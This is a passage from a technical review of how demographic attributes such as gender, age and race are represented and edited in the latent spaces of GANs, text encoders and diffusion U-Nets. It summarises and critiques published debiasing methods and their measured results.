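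In the paper's pictures, faces that had turned male as they aged stayed female after the correction, and glasses could be added without changing age or gender. The correction protects only the attributes that someone has measured. In one example in the extended paper, an edit that held age and eyeglasses constant made the hair merge with the background, because the conditions did not include a direction for the background.

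### The Z and W spaces of StyleGAN

PGGAN feeds its random vector only into the first layer. StyleGAN uses a small network to convert its random vector, z, into another vector, w, and then feeds w to every layer. The possible values of z form the Z space, and the possible values of w form the W space. Z has to follow a normal distribution, whereas W can take whatever shape suits the training data.

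Shen and colleagues found that nearly all the attribute directions in StyleGAN's W space were perpendicular to one another. To test whether editing one attribute also changed the others, they moved 2,000 faces along each direction and scored them again. Moving along the age direction raised the "male" score by 0.35 in PGGAN, 0.18 in StyleGAN's Z space and only 0.03 in W. It raised the eyeglasses score by 0.08, 0.32 and 0.20 respectively, so editing age in W barely affected gender but still tended to add glasses.

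Conditional editing can't remove the glasses in W because the age and glasses directions are already perpendicular, so there is no projection to subtract. The earlier link between angle and correlation also fails in W. If the vectors w have covariance matrix Σ, their coordinates along n₁ and n₂ have covariance n₁ᵀΣn₂, which may be large even when n₁ᵀn₂ is zero. Shen and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN learned ageing and glasses as a single coupled style. In Z, where the directions overlap, subtracting the projection did separate the two.

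Each of StyleGAN's 18 layers receives w, so an edit can also target only some of them. Changing just the third and fourth layers raised the gender score by 0.44, compared with 0.45 for all layers. The effect on age was spread over the third to eighth layers. The last ten layers had almost no effect on the five attributes the study scored, but they mainly control texture, including skin colour, which was not one of the five.

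### Transects: using directions to test face classifiers

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial gender classifiers on portraits of parliamentarians from Africa and Scandinavia, and reported that the classifiers made most of their errors on dark-skinned women. The groups in those portraits also differ in other traits. For example, almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair, so the errors could be due to hair length rather than skin tone. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues tried to separate such causes in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) by using transects, which are grids of generated faces in which each axis changes one attribute.

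The researchers had people label 5,000 random StyleGAN2 faces instead of using automatic labels as InterFaceGAN does, because a biased classifier would pass its bias on to the directions. They fitted linear models to these labels in the W space and made each attribute's direction perpendicular to the others. Before this step, shortening the hair made faces look more masculine, so some attributes overlap in W. The skin-colour direction was already nearly perpendicular to the rest.

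The team then generated 1,000 transects, each with eight faces covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Annotators rated these and the original 5,000 faces for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and realism, with five ratings per question, for a total of 520,000. The analysis used the annotators' ratings rather than the intended attributes because some faces intended as women looked like men. Removing unrealistic, ambiguous and young faces left 5,335 images.

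The team tested two gender classifiers it had trained, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a more balanced dataset. On the parliamentarians' portraits, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the transects, they made more errors on women than on men, especially women with short hair, but changing skin tone had no consistent effect. In a regression on all the rated attributes, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age accounted for the errors, while skin colour contributed negligibly.

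This supports hair length as an explanation for these two classifiers, but the team did not run the commercial systems on the transects. The edits also changed features they were not meant to change. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which may be why long-haired men were not misclassified more often. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which annotators had not been asked about. If earrings made the classifiers more likely to label a face as a woman's, they could have hidden a real effect of dark skin.

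### Where one direction is not enough

A single straight direction suits attributes that fit on one scale, but a person's identity or hairstyle doesn't. Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues (2022), in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, measured identity with 512 numbers from a face-recognition network and hairstyle with the colours of all the pixels in the hair region. At each point in latent space, they estimated how small steps in every direction would change both measurements. For a small step δ, the method looks for a large value of

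(δᵀA_cδ) / (δᵀA_fδ)

where the numerator approximates the squared change in the features that should vary, such as hair, and the denominator the squared change in those that should stay fixed, such as identity. After each step it computes new directions, so the path can curve. Over 50 starting faces, curved paths preserved identity better than straight ones while changing the hair about as much.

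The global direction worked at least as well as the local method for gender. Most generated faces look clearly male or female, so a small step barely changes apparent gender and gives the local method little information about which direction to take. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found that paths starting from light-skinned faces varied more than those starting from dark-skinned faces, which they attribute to the generator's bias towards white faces.

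Large edits along a group direction can replace the person. Fard, Mahoor and colleagues (2023), in *GANalyzer*, edited 10,000 faces from the StyleGAN family by giving extra weight, α, to the average latent vector of the target group. A face-recognition system then checked whether each edited face still matched the original:

| Edit | α | Faces that reached the target label | Faces still recognised as the same person |
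|---|---|---|---|
| Woman to man | 2.5 | 94.4% | 79.7% |
| Woman to man | 4.0 | 99.6% | 41.9% |
| Man to woman | 2.5 | 66.5% | 99.7% |
| Man to woman | 4.0 | 97.1% | 92.8% |
| White to Black | 1.5 | 16.2% | 84.7% |
| White to Black | 2.0 | 76.6% | 79.6% |
| White to Black | 2.5 | 98.4% | 29.2% |

The average latent vectors for each group were entangled with other attributes. The averages for faces labelled "Black" and "angry" each produced a man, and the average for "old" produced an angry-looking man with glasses. Fard and colleagues reduced this entanglement by subtracting some of the average vector for "man".

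An edit that changes who the person appears to be undermines a matched comparison such as a transect, but this matters much less if the goal is a balanced set of new faces.

### Balancing the outputs by changing the sampling

Sampling latent vectors differently can change a GAN's group shares without retraining. Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, did this for StyleGAN2 trained on the 70,000 FFHQ portraits. For each group, they applied the project-then-add edit from the toy example to random latent vectors, moving them onto the attribute's hyperplane and then a fixed distance to the desired side. Because real attributes are not perfectly linear, they used a classifier to discard faces that still had the wrong label. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, to each group's remaining latent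 vectors and drew equal numbers of new vectors from each mixture.

Tan and colleagues measure imbalance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares, which is 0 for a balanced set. For Black versus non-Black faces, it was 0.576 in FFHQ, 0.603 in StyleGAN2's ordinary outputs and 0.0003 after resampling. Assuming natural logarithms, these values correspond to about 2.5%, 1.8% and nearly 50% Black faces. Balancing two attributes at once was harder, and the divergence for the four combinations of age and gender fell from 0.121 to 0.020. The same classifier filters the latent vectors and provides the labels for the final score, so human viewers might see less balance than these figures indicate.

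Another approach is to swap parts of faces. In *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021), men smiled less often than women in the GAN samples, as they do in CelebA-HQ. The same kind of imbalance had distorted White's smile vector. Swapping mouths between generated faces brought the rates for men and women closer together.

### Amplification and truncation

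Tan and colleagues concluded from their figures that the GAN amplifies the bias in its data. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA on three sets of 12,000 faces that were 20%, 50% and 80% Black, with white faces making up the rest. Human annotators labelled 1,000 images from each generator, and the racial proportions matched those in the training data within the margin of error. The same was true for a generator trained on FFHQ, whose photographs they labelled as 69% white and 4% Black.

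These findings are compatible because a share of 4% in a sample of 1,000 images has a margin of error of more than one percentage point, so the annotation could easily have missed a drop as small as the one from 2.5% to 1.8%. Any amplification in training was therefore slight.

Truncation has a much larger effect. Users of StyleGAN often improve image quality by pulling each latent vector towards the average w̄:

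w′ = w̄ + γ(w − w̄)

At γ = 1 truncation changes nothing, and at γ = 0 every image shows the same average face. In the FFHQ generator, the share of faces that annotators labelled as Black fell from 4% without truncation to 0% at γ = 0.5, while the white share rose. To see how this can happen, suppose the generator draws a Black face only when a normally distributed coordinate lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above its mean, which happens 4% of the time. Setting γ to 0.5 halves every sample's distance from the mean, so only samples that started more than 3.5 standard deviations above it, or about 0.02%, still produce a Black face.

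Truncation increases the share of whichever group is in the majority. Maluleke and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label 10,000 images at each of eleven truncation levels. As truncation increased, the generator trained on 80% Black faces produced an even larger Black majority.

Truncation is still used because it makes the pictures look better, and annotators did prefer the more heavily truncated images. They also consistently rated white faces as more realistic than Black ones, in both real photographs and generated images. Choosing a truncation level by human ratings could therefore favour white faces twice, through the truncation itself and through the raters' bias.

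## Demographic directions in the text encoder

A preference for one group can enter a text-to-image generator as early as the prompt. If the text encoder's vectors for "a photo of a doctor" already resemble those for "a photo of a male doctor", correcting them takes much less work than changing the image network. According to *LightFair* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 123 million parameters in its text encoder and 860 million in its image network, a U-Net.

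### Measuring the lean of a neutral prompt

CLIP can summarise a whole prompt in one vector of length 1, so the dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity. To see how a neutral prompt leans, researchers compare its vector z with the vectors of two explicit prompts:

lean(z) = z · p_male − z · p_female = z · (p_male − p_female)

A lean of zero means that the neutral prompt is equally similar to both. The right-hand side is, up to scale, the coordinate of z along a gender direction computed from text alone. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) found clear leans even in prompts about hair colour. The prompt for one colour had a similarity of 0.83 to "male" and 0.78 to "female", while the prompt for the other had 0.77 and 0.85.

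Han and colleagues tested whether a prompt's gender lean predicts the gender balance of its images. They compared the CLIP embeddings of prompts for 80 occupations with the average CLIP vectors of generated images of men and women, then generated 500 images per occupation. The further a prompt leaned toward one gender, the more lopsided its images were. This correlation doesn't show that the text encoder causes the imbalance, because CLIP and the U-Net both learned from captioned web images and could have picked up the same association separately.

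Directions from pairs of prompts are seldom clean. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, added the difference between two contrasting prompts to a prompt's embedding. The intended attribute changed, but so did much of the rest of the picture. They therefore learn a vector d by optimisation, much as earlier work did in the U-Net bottleneck:

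d* = argmin over d of Σ ‖ε_θ(xₜ, c + d, t) − ε̃(xₜ, c_target, t)‖²

Here c is the embedding of "a person", c_target is the embedding of "a male person", and ε̃ is the generator's guided noise estimate for the second prompt.

### Projection and calibration

Chuang and colleagues began with the projection that Bolukbasi had used on word embeddings. They put the vectors of prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" into the columns of a matrix A and computed

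P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that projecting out the explicit prompts, and not just the difference between them, can destroy content. Suppose the first coordinate represents "doctor" and the second gender, with (1, 0.5) for the male doctor, (1, −0.5) for the female doctor and (1, 0.2) for the neutral prompt. Projecting out both explicit vectors reduces the neutral one to (0, 0), which erases "doctor" along with gender. Projecting out only their difference leaves (1, 0), which removes gender and keeps "doctor".

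For image generation, Chuang and colleagues dropped P₀, because they wanted to balance gender and not erase it. They kept only a second step, calibration, which uses a set S of prompt pairs such as "a photo of a male engineer" and "a photo of a female engineer":

z* = (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹ z

The matrix shrinks z along the directions in which the pairs differ and leaves its other components unchanged. The team computed it once from 80 professions, with λ = 500, and applied it to 20 others. The average distance between the male and female versions of a prompt fell from 0.56 to 0.14 for the original 80 professions and from 0.54 to 0.16 for the other 20. If every pair had differed along the same direction, this λ would have cut the distance to less than 0.01. Much of the remaining difference must therefore lie in directions that vary with the profession, which a single shared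 gender direction can't fully capture.

The effect on race was modest. On the unseen professions, the Fairness Discrepancy, which has a maximum of 0.894 for five groups, fell from 0.723 to 0.589 by human labels. By CLIP's labels it fell from 0.528 to 0.455, so the automatic classifier missed much of the skew that people saw.

Lian and colleagues tested how such edits affect images when the prompt does name a gender. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, they took the five explicit prompts whose images matched the text worst and had three people check 500 images. The unedited model produced the requested gender in 75.4% of them, compared with 53.4% after projection and 56.6% after calibration, both close to chance. Lian and colleagues describe calibration as an extension of projection, so they may have applied both at once, which Chuang and colleagues had avoided for images.

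Their own edit projects along the differences between groups and deliberately leaves some of the bias. By their formula, about 38% of a small bias remains. Accuracy on the explicit prompts stayed at 74.6%. On neutral prompts, the average share of the more common gender fell from 84% to 78%, the same as with full projection.

### FairImagen

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, start from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions that preserve most of the variation in a set of vectors. Their training set consists of short prompts with a known group, such as "a lady playing computer". A fairness penalty makes the method avoid directions that carry the group means:

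minimise −Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

The columns of P are the directions to keep, Σ is the covariance matrix of the prompt vectors, and B has one row per group. FairImagen then replaces each token vector e of a new prompt with PPᵀe and does the same to the vector that summarises the whole prompt. Keeping fewer directions made the outputs fairer but less faithful to the prompt.

Projection alone tended to give bland results, such as the paper's example of a clean-shaven, overly neutral firefighter. The method therefore adds some of a group's direction back to the summary vector, in an amount drawn at random from the values found in that group's training prompts. An ablation shows that the two steps depend on each other. The fairness score for gender was 0.455 with both steps, 0.167 when the random amount was added in a random direction instead of the group's, and 0.136 without the projection. The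 toy example of CEOs and nurses shows a similar pattern.

To handle gender and race together, Fu and colleagues treat each combination, such as "Asian female", as a separate group. This gave fairness scores of 0.429 for gender and 0.325 for race. Removing the attributes one after the other gave 0.106 for gender and 0.345 for race.

The edit hardly affects prompts such as "the Pope" or "a middle ages blacksmith", which still produce mostly men. Fu and colleagues count this as a strength because the skew is historically accurate. It also means that the projection leaves enough information in the embedding to steer the generator towards one gender.

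### Editing the weights that read the prompt

An older approach leaves the embedding as it is and changes how the image network reads it. Each cross-attention layer multiplies a token vector c by two matrices. One product, the key, determines which image positions draw on that token, and the other, the value, is the information they receive. Hadas Orgad, Bahjat Kawar and Yonatan Belinkov introduced TIME in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). It replaces each such matrix W with the W′ that minimises

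Σ ‖W′cᵢ − Wcᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

where the cᵢ are the token vectors of "a CEO" and the cᵢ* are the matching vectors of "a female CEO". The solution needs no training:

W′ = (λW + Σ Wcᵢ*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

With a small λ, the layer processes "a CEO" almost as if the prompt were "a female CEO". A larger λ weakens the edit. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE), by Rohit Gandikota and colleagues (2024), extends this formula with a list of prompts whose keys and values must stay the same. To balance an occupation, UCE moves the occupation's target towards a weighted mixture of group words and adjusts the weights based on the generated images.

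Both methods apply a fixed shift to a given word, so the right strength depends on how biased that word is before the edit. Li, Chen and colleagues add that such edits are tailored to the chosen words and work less well on related ones.

### LightFair

Han and colleagues retrain the text encoder itself, using LoRA, a technique that adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. For a given occupation, the generator first makes images from explicit prompts, and CLIP's image encoder averages them into one centre per group. Training then minimises

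ℓ = ℓ_o + λ₁ℓ_q + λ₂ℓ_reg

The first term is the standard deviation of the similarities between the neutral prompt and the group centres, which is zero when the prompt is equally similar to all of them. The second applies the same idea to image quality, so that "a female doctor" matches pictures of female doctors as well as "a male doctor" matches pictures of male doctors. The third keeps the neutral prompt close to the centre of all the images. In an ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the three terms together cut the gap between the shares of men and women from 70 percentage points to 45. Reducing the influence of image backgrounds on the centres cut the gap further, to 34.

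The original encoder guides the first quarter of the generation steps, and the retrained one guides the rest. Switching earlier added stray objects to the images, and switching much later left the gender skew unchanged.

The paper includes a proof that the groups appear in equal shares exactly when they are equally distant from the prompt. But the proof assumes that a group's probability depends only on its distance from the prompt's vector, so it excludes any preference that the image network might add.

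### Effects on the share of men and women

The next table shows the share of whichever gender was more common for a prompt, averaged over prompts and calculated from the published gender scores. Perfect balance would be close to 50%.

| Edit | Generator | Neutral prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, tested by Chuang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 20 unseen professions | 83% | 76% |
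| Calibration, tested by Lian and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 34 occupations | 84% | 79% |
| Calibration, tested by Han and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6 occupations | 93% | 72% |
| TIME, tested by Han and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 occupations | 87% | 83% |
| UCE, tested by Han and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 occupations | 87% | 89% |
| FairImagen | Stable Diffusion 3 | 100 occupations | 92% | 72% |
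| LightFair | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 occupations | 87% | 65% |
| LightFair | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6 occupations | 93% | 67% |

In the first three rows, calibration on the same generator moved the average by 7, 5 or 21 points, depending on the test. Han and colleagues used only six occupations (doctors, CEOs, taxi drivers, nurses, artists and teachers), with a strong initial skew. They also found that calibration lowered an automatic aesthetic score from 5.12 to 3.53, a far larger drop than any other edit caused on that generator.

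The TIME and UCE figures come from a competing paper, so they may understate what those methods can do after careful tuning. UCE did reduce racial skew in the same test, narrowing the gap between the most and least common of three racial groups from 81 points to 66. LightFair narrowed it to 27.

LightFair has the best results in the table, but its advantage shrinks on ordinary language. On 30 captions from a web dataset that mention the same kinds of occupation in varied scenes, it reduced the gap between men and women in Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 61 points to 48.

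### Single coordinates and subspaces

All of these edits treat gender as a direction or a group of directions. A competing method, Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID), treats it as a set of individual coordinates. It trains a random forest to predict an attribute from CLIP vectors, picks the 100 coordinates most important to the forest's predictions, and overwrites them with average values from images that the forest classified with low confidence. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three assumptions behind SFID on 512-entry CLIP vectors.

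In the FairFace portraits, gender shared more of its top coordinates with race and age than chance would predict, which is evidence against the assumption that different attributes occupy different coordinates. Of the top 100 coordinates for each attribute, gender and race shared 37, age and gender 31, and age and race 20. Zhao and colleagues call these overlaps severe entanglement, but two random sets of 100 out of 512 would share about 20, so the overlap between age and race is no more than chance.

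SFID also relies on the same coordinates being important in different datasets. FairFace and FACET, a collection of photographs of people at work, shared 40 of their top 100 gender coordinates. That is twice the overlap expected by chance, but it means most of the coordinates SFID overwrites on new images are the wrong ones.

The most damaging result for SFID is that a linear probe still predicted gender with 94.0% accuracy after the method had overwritten 100 coordinates, compared with 94.7% before. Accuracy for race and age also fell by less than one percentage point. This is expected if the information is spread across many coordinates. For example, a gender direction with equal weight on all 512 coordinates would keep 90% of its length after losing 100 of them.

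Zhao and colleagues propose Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD) instead. It runs INLP, the repeated train-and-project procedure described earlier, and collects the directions it finds as the rows of a matrix U. It then computes

x″ = x(I − UᵀU) + UᵀU x̄

with x as a row vector in the first term. The vector x̄ is the average over images that a classifier found hard to label, so every edited vector gets the same neutral value along the removed directions. The probe's accuracy then depended on how many directions SPD removed:

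| Gender directions removed | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy | Age accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |

Gender came out cleanly, but other attributes did not. Removing ten age directions reduced gender accuracy to 55.5% and race accuracy to 30.8%.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the small effect of a single direction as a sign that gender occupies a subspace, but the effect could also be small because SPD removes the weight vectors of probes. The theorem behind LEACE shows that removing the difference between the two group means instead would stop linear probes from detecting gender in one step. The experiment is therefore good evidence against editing coordinates, but weaker evidence that many directions are needed.

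The image tests used SDXL and CoDi, a multimodal generator, with 83 occupations and ten images per prompt. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, labelled the gender in each image. The skew score is the average share of images showing the more common gender for neutral prompts. With ten images per prompt, a perfectly balanced generator would score about 62%, because most sets of ten would not split five to five.

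| | Skew on neutral prompts | Wrong gender on explicit prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, unedited | 83.3% | 2.4% |
| SDXL with SFID | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| SDXL with SPD | 78.7% | 0.8% |
| CoDi, unedited | 84.9% | 5.5% |
| CoDi with SFID | 82.8% | 2.6% |
| CoDi with SPD | 81.2% | 2.5% |

SPD thus closed about a fifth of the gap to gender balance in SDXL and a sixth in CoDi. Errors on prompts that specify a gender fell by more than half, though they were already rare, and SFID did about as well on them. Oddly, removing gender from the encoded text helped the generator draw the specified gender. Some information from the word "man" must survive the edit, and perhaps the edit mainly weakens the occupation's influence on which gender is drawn.

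Scoring both kinds of prompt also exposes edits that fail badly. DeAR, an earlier method, raised the skew in SDXL to 99.9%. Its error rates on explicit prompts imply that the edited model drew one gender correctly every time but got 89% of requests for the other wrong.

### Whether controlling the text is enough

Text edits can balance the outputs only if the image network adds no strong bias of its own, and it probably does add one. The portrait model P2 takes no prompt and still generates more women than men, so a denoising network can be skewed without any text. Even when a prompt names a gender, the image doesn't always match it. Unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the wrong gender in a quarter of the images for the five prompts it matched worst.

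In the subspace paper, Zhao and colleagues used SPD on CLIP for image search, where similarity between vectors decides the result. Gender skew fell by 59% for one version of CLIP and 38% for another. In image generation, the score fell by about 5%. The two scores have different scales, and the search test edited the image vectors as well as the text, but the contrast is what one would expect if much of the skew arises after the text encoder.

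Han and colleagues conclude that the U-Net amplifies gender bias in the text. For six occupations, they measured the bias between text vectors and between the corresponding image vectors, and it was larger between the image vectors. That difference may not show amplification, because similarities between two texts and between two images can run on different scales in CLIP. Better evidence comes from their test combining their encoder with a U-Net that other researchers had fine-tuned for fairness. The gap between men and women was 30 points with the encoder alone, 38 with the fine-tuned U-Net alone and 23 with both.

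*Plug-and-Play Interpretable Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam and Akhtar, 2025) describes two add-on modules, one that shifts the prompt's embedding and one that shifts the activations of the U-Net. Users can run either or both. The U-Net module gave the best control in the first 30% of the denoising steps, roughly the same steps in which LightFair uses the original encoder.

A second objection is that a prompt halfway between "male" and "female" may produce an androgynous person instead of an even mix of men and women. Fu and colleagues saw signs of this and added their noise step to counter it. Han and colleagues counted the "doctor" images that a classifier gave a 45% to 55% chance of being male, and found 5 in 100 with their encoder and 6 in 100 without it. They attribute this to the U-Net's training images, in which most people look clearly male or female, so it generates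 one or the other. The result answers the objection for one occupation, but their explanation implies that the U-Net ultimately determines which gender appears.

The main argument for text edits is that they add almost no generation time and, with a matrix like that of Chuang and colleagues, need no training or images. The same method can be used on other models, but each text encoder has its own space and so needs its own vectors and matrix. The results may not carry over as well. When Han and colleagues tried their method on a version of Stable Diffusion with a transformer in place of the U-Net, the gap between men and women only fell from 33 points to 29. In an MM-DiT, the image tokens also change the text tokens during generation, so an edit made at the start may not last.

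## Reading social attributes in the U-Net bottleneck

Editing the text removes only part of the skew, so the image network is a likely source of the rest. Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model has no single latent vector to search. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) finds no agreement on which of several candidates should count as a diffusion model's latent space.

The starting noise is the closest counterpart to a GAN's random vector. If the system adds no further randomness during denoising, the same noise and prompt always produce the same image, and moving gradually from one noise sample to another changes the image smoothly. But Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, point out that adjusting the noise to match a description such as "smiling face" tends to distort the picture or change the wrong thing. They found that editing the U-Net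 bottleneck works better and doesn't require retraining the network.

### The asymmetric reverse process

Each step of deterministic denoising has two parts. The system uses the estimated noise ε to predict the clean image, P, and then adds a slightly smaller amount of the same noise back, D, to get the input for the next step:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Pₜ + Dₜ

Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε) / √ᾱₜ

Dₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε

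Kwon and colleagues showed that adding a shift Δε to the noise estimate at every step has almost no effect on the image, because the shift changes the two terms in opposite directions. For example, if ᾱ rises from 0.5 to 0.505 in one step, the shift changes the first term by −0.711Δε and the second by +0.704Δε, a net change of only −0.007Δε.

Their solution, the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp), shifts P and leaves D as it was. In the example, the full −0.711Δε then remains, about 100 times as much as before. They also moved the edit from the noise estimate to the bottleneck activations h:

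xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · Pₜ(ε(xₜ | hₜ + Δhₜ)) + Dₜ(ε(xₜ | hₜ))

The network runs twice at each step, once with the added Δh to compute P and once without it to compute D.

To find Δh for an attribute, the method trains a small network. The training aligns the change in the image's CLIP vector with the difference between CLIP's vectors for two descriptions, such as "face" and "smiling face", and penalizes unnecessary changes to the picture. The paper's examples include edits to gender and age. Because CLIP defines the target, these edits can introduce CLIP's own associations.

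The edit applies only to the early steps, which set the broad content of the image. Ordinary denoising follows, and the last steps add fresh noise to improve quality. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still builds on this three-stage schedule. In a survey, 80 people preferred the edited faces 95% of the time over those from a method that retrains the whole network.

The asymmetry is helpful but not essential. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, shifted both terms and got very similar edits after adjusting the strength. The cancellation argument covers one step at a time, and the small remainders can add up. Ten steps like the one above would leave about −0.07Δε, so a larger shift can still change the image. Shifting both terms also halves the computation, since the network runs only once per step.

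### What makes h-space usable

H-space consists of the bottleneck activations at all denoising steps. In the face model that Haas and colleagues studied, each step has an 8 by 8 grid with 512 numbers at every position, or 32,768 numbers in total. Kwon and colleagues reported that edits in this space have several useful properties:

- **The same effect across images.** A Δh that they optimised to make one person smile also made other people smile, while a shift in the noise estimate distorted the other images. Averaging Δh over 20 samples gave almost the same results.
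- **Linearity.** Doubling Δh strengthens the change, and reversing its sign reverses the change, although the training never included negative edits. Adding the vectors for "young" and "sad" produces both changes at once.
- **Consistency across timesteps.** A single vector, averaged over the editing steps, worked about as well as a separate vector for each step.
- **Robustness.** Random shifts as long as the smile vector left the pictures realistic. Comparable random shifts in the noise estimate severely distorted them.

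The evidence for these properties is mostly example pictures from generators that take no prompt and produce only one kind of image, such as faces or churches. Kwon and colleagues wrote that h-space in Stable Diffusion would need separate study. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) found that each prompt had its own set of directions in Stable Diffusion's noisy latents, whereas generators without prompts had directions that worked for all images. If h-space behaves similarly, a gender direction from "a photo of a nurse" may not suit "a photo of a pilot". More encouragingly, *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that in a latent diffusion model, the h-space activations for different artists' styles formed separate clusters at all four noise levels tested.

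Unlike PGGAN's latent vectors, the activations in h-space have no known distribution, so it is hard to tell when an edit goes too far. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, where they trained a network to find directions without labels. On handwritten digits, the first version pushed every image towards the same meaningless pattern, so they had to add a second network that penalises unrealistic images.

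### Directions with and without labels

Haas and colleagues looked for directions in a diffusion model trained on CelebA's celebrity portraits. Their simplest method generates many random faces, records the bottleneck activations and runs principal component analysis separately at each denoising step to find the directions of greatest variation, called components. A person then works out what each component does by looking at pictures edited along it. Several components changed gender, age, pose or smile, and gender and pose were among the strongest. Steps of the same length in random directions made only minor changes, and longer steps ruined the pictures.

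The method identified gender and age as major sources of variation without labels, though a person still had to name them. This result may depend on the data and the procedure. The same method gave less interpretable directions for churches and bedrooms. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* also tried principal components in h-space and found that edits to expression, rotation and age came with severe distortion or entanglement.

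A second method starts from a single image and looks for the small change in h that affects the predicted picture most. The Jacobian matrix J describes how the noise estimate responds to small changes in h, and its singular value decomposition ranks the possible directions:

J = ∂ε/∂h = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V with the largest singular values have the greatest effect. They made local changes, such as opening the eyes or mouth and raising the eyebrows, and had similar effects on other faces. The demographic directions came from analyzing many images, probably because gender and age involve changes all over the face.

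The labelled method uses a classifier to score generated faces for CelebA's 40 attributes. To find the direction for an attribute, it subtracts the average activation of the lowest-scoring faces from that of the highest-scoring ones. A few labelled examples were enough to find a smiling direction in h-space, but finding a comparable one in the starting noise took more than 200. The paper reports directions for gender, age, glasses, hats, smiles and pose, but none for race, which is not among CelebA's labels.

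Haas and colleagues also swapped the bottleneck activations of two faces while keeping the starting noise and all later noise fixed. High-level features such as gender moved with the activations, while the backgrounds stayed in place. This is evidence that the generator uses the information in the bottleneck, and it is more direct than evidence from a probe, though the paper shows the result only in pictures.

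### Separating gender from age and glasses

The directions from labelled faces were heavily entangled. To separate them, Haas and colleagues subtracted from each direction its overlap with the others, a correction that Shen and colleagues had used in GANs. They tested the correction by editing 100 faces along each of five directions and measuring the change in CLIP's score for each attribute. They repeated this ten times with new faces. The table shows the changes for three of the five directions, before and after the correction.

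| Edit | Change in gender score | Change in age score | Change in glasses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.01 |
| Age | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.40 → 0.38 |
| Glasses | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.32 → 0.38 |

Before the correction, adding glasses changed the gender score twice as much as the glasses score. The gender score also changed by exactly 0.66 for all three edits, and for adding a hat. This looks like a ceiling, perhaps because nearly every edited face had already reached the same gender. If so, a weaker edit might have revealed differences in entanglement that don't appear in the table.

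The correction greatly reduced the unwanted changes to gender, but it also weakened the gender edit, because subtracting the overlaps shortens the vector. Ageing a face still added glasses almost as often as before, as it did in StyleGAN's W space. The corrected glasses direction also changed the hat score by 0.36, up from 0.14, so removing the overlap between directions does not guarantee separate effects on the image.

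### SCALEX

The face models take no prompt, so they cannot show how a generator represents a word such as "pilot". In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL by comparing the bottleneck activations that different prompts produce. *SCALEX* extends their earlier *Decoding Diffusion* (2024).

Activations recorded during ordinary denoising change considerably between steps, even if a well-chosen edit vector works at all of them. SCALEX avoids this variation by using a latent consistency model, a version of the generator trained to predict the finished image in a single step from any level of noise. A ready-made LoRA converts Stable Diffusion into such a model. Zeng and colleagues run the first prediction, save the bottleneck activations and skip the steps that would refine the picture. This takes about 1.1 seconds per prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and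 needs no training or labels. The activations come from a modified network, but a "male to female" vector found this way also worked in the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, at least in example pictures.

For each profession, they compare a neutral prompt with a female and a male version:

Δ = d(h_f, h₀) − d(h_m, h₀)

Here h₀, h_f and h_m are the activations for the three prompts, and d is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). A positive Δ means the neutral prompt's activations are closer to those of the male version. The measure has the same form as the one for a neutral prompt's lean in the text encoder, but it uses activations from the image network.

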